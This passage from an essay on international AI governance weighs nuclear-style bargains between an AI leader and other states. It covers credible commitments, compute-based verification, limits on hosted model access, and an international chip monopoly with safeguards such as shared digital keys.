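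Suppose a state values its own programme at 60 and the leader offers it benefits worth 10 a year in return for restraint. If there is a 10% chance each year that the leader stops providing them for good, the state can expect benefits worth 100 in total, so it accepts. If the chance is 30%, it can expect only about 33 and refuses. To change that, the leader could nearly double the yearly benefits, or it could give the state enough control to make breaking the promise difficult, for example through a veto, which may be valuable mainly as insurance.

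### Can the leader be held to its promise?

The record of similar bargains is discouraging. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and other help. An American-led group started building the first reactor only in 2002 and stopped the next year, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Each side could say the other had broken the deal, and Miller points out that North Korea then acquired nuclear weapons in 2006.

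Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A government deciding whether to trust an American offer on AI would remember that withdrawal and how Washington cut off its own allies in June 2026.

Promises to share money have a poor record too. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but GovAI notes that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment.

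*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make a promise more believable. The leader could put assets in escrow with a third party, which would hand them over if the leader cheated. The two sides could also move in small steps. For example, China could pause its most advanced work but keep its laboratories, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement after six months.

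The essay admits that these methods might all fail if the leader gets so far ahead that it no longer fears any penalty. In the example above, suppose everyone expects the leader to reach that point after three years. Even if the leader is perfectly honest until then, the state can count on benefits worth only 30, half the value of its own programme. To be worth accepting, the offer would have to include something the leader couldn't take back, or a form of control that would still work once the leader was that far ahead.

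### Can the recipient's restraint be checked?

AI leaves fewer physical traces than nuclear weapons, for which inspectors look for particular materials that a bomb needs several kilograms of. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but it looks the same from outside whether its chips are used to design medicines or to train a hacking model. Software and data are even harder to find. Chips are the best thing to check because few companies can make the most advanced ones.

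The partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described in the first section, would have an international agency monitor how countries regulate powerful AI, using computing power as its main measure. But any limit on computing power goes out of date. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halves every six months. At that rate, after two years a country could stay within a fixed limit and still build what would once have needed sixteen times as much computing power. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would require another negotiation.

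Emery-Xu and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that the nuclear treaty's intrusive inspections apply mainly to countries without the bomb. They found no clear case in which major powers agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no good substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not such a case, because nuclear weapons were already a better substitute and the treaty has no inspectors.

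AI could make states even less willing to accept inspections, because a cyber weapon, unlike a missile, may stop working once a rival has seen it. Any check would also have to detect cheating early enough for others to respond. For example, inspectors who needed six months to notice secret training would be too late if a country could train a decisive model in four.

This makes the nuclear precedent more useful for middle-sized countries than for China. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could agree to buy AI services and let inspectors count its chips without changing the balance between the great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the tenth country to get a nuclear bomb matters far less than the first.

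### Can the benefits be separated from the weapons?

An ordinary power reactor can't make a bomb by itself. Its owner would also need a plant to extract plutonium or enrich uranium, and the Emirates gave up both activities. The closest equivalent for AI would be a promise not to train very large models or hold their weights, in return for hosted access to someone else's models.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to limit what the recipient gets. The leader could offer specialised models instead of general ones, or models one to three generations old. It could also slow the service down, or allow its chips to be used for running existing models but not for training new ones. Hosted access would then be a little like imported reactor fuel, in that the recipient could use the technology without gaining the means to make it.

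The comparison fails when recipients have an alternative. A country that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one, which wasn't possible with American reactor fuel. Model weights given to one country could also spread to others because, unlike the Cirus reactor, they can be copied.

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without getting the dangerous technology behind it. If the same chips turn out to be essential for both an ordinary economy and advanced military AI, a treaty restricting them would be very hard to maintain. Whether the benefits can be separated from the technology may depend on the use. The United States already shares tracking data with China to prevent satellite collisions, as GovAI points out, and China needs no American satellite technology to benefit from it. The benefits of medical research are harder to separate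 from dangerous technology, since the drug-discovery model also produced poisons.

### Who gains from the bargain?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divided the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect any similar agreement on AI to create the same kind of division, even if the excluded countries receive generous benefits. Exclusion could harm them more than it does under the nuclear treaty, because a country can prosper without nuclear weapons but may struggle if others control the technology its economy depends on.

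The leader could also use the benefits to control those who accept them. GovAI gives the example of a country that gets cheap AI on condition that it uses only the provider's cloud services and builds no competing model. If the provider later withdraws, the country may be worse off than if it had refused. The partners discussed at the G7 meeting in Evian could face this problem too, especially if Washington chose them for loyalty rather than need.

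The coalition in Amodei's plan wants to promote democracy and isolate its worst adversaries, so those adversaries' rulers would risk losing power by accepting its offer. China's leaders might refuse even if they valued AI medicines. Dropping the demand for democracy would make the bargain easier to accept, but cheaper services and better security could help an autocratic government stay in office. Giving such a government medicines and crop forecasts would do less harm than giving it software for tracking its citizens.

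Competition between suppliers makes such conditions hard to enforce. During the Cold War the Soviet Union, like the United States, opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and it used fuel supplies and inspections to control its allies' programmes. But China and the United States now compete to supply AI to other countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative promises shared benefits, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries.

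Sustaining a bargain for decades is hard even without a rival supplier. Companies want to sell to the excluded countries, and powerful states overlook cheating by their friends, as the exemption for India showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that controls tend to weaken as the danger seems to fade. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced strict export controls with looser ones.

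### An international monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues also reconsider a proposal from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government in 1946. The report concluded that inspections alone couldn't make rival countries safe from nuclear weapons, and it proposed an international body to control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines. The version that the United States presented to the United Nations would have let it keep its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

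An AI monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips, so nobody could train the most powerful models without it. Countries could still write their own software and analyse their own data. Inspections would be easier than under a system of limits, because inspectors would look for unauthorised collections of chips instead of judging what each data centre was doing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a related body that would share the benefits of AI among its members and give a say to countries that would otherwise have no part in developing it.

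Whoever captured such a body would have enormous power, and poorer countries would have good reason to fear that rich ones would run it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two safeguards. Each government could hold a digital key, and no large training run could start until all of them agreed. The body could also keep its computers where any major power could destroy them, so that nobody could seize them and keep using them. With either safeguard, a rival would not have to rely on a promise, because it could stop the project on its own.

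Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between a monopoly, verified limits and a treaty against proliferation. A monopoly does the most to solve the problem of trust, but the leader would have to give up its lead, which the United States was unwilling to do first in 1946. The monopoly would also have to begin before too many chips and powerful open-weight models were beyond its control, and both are already widespread.
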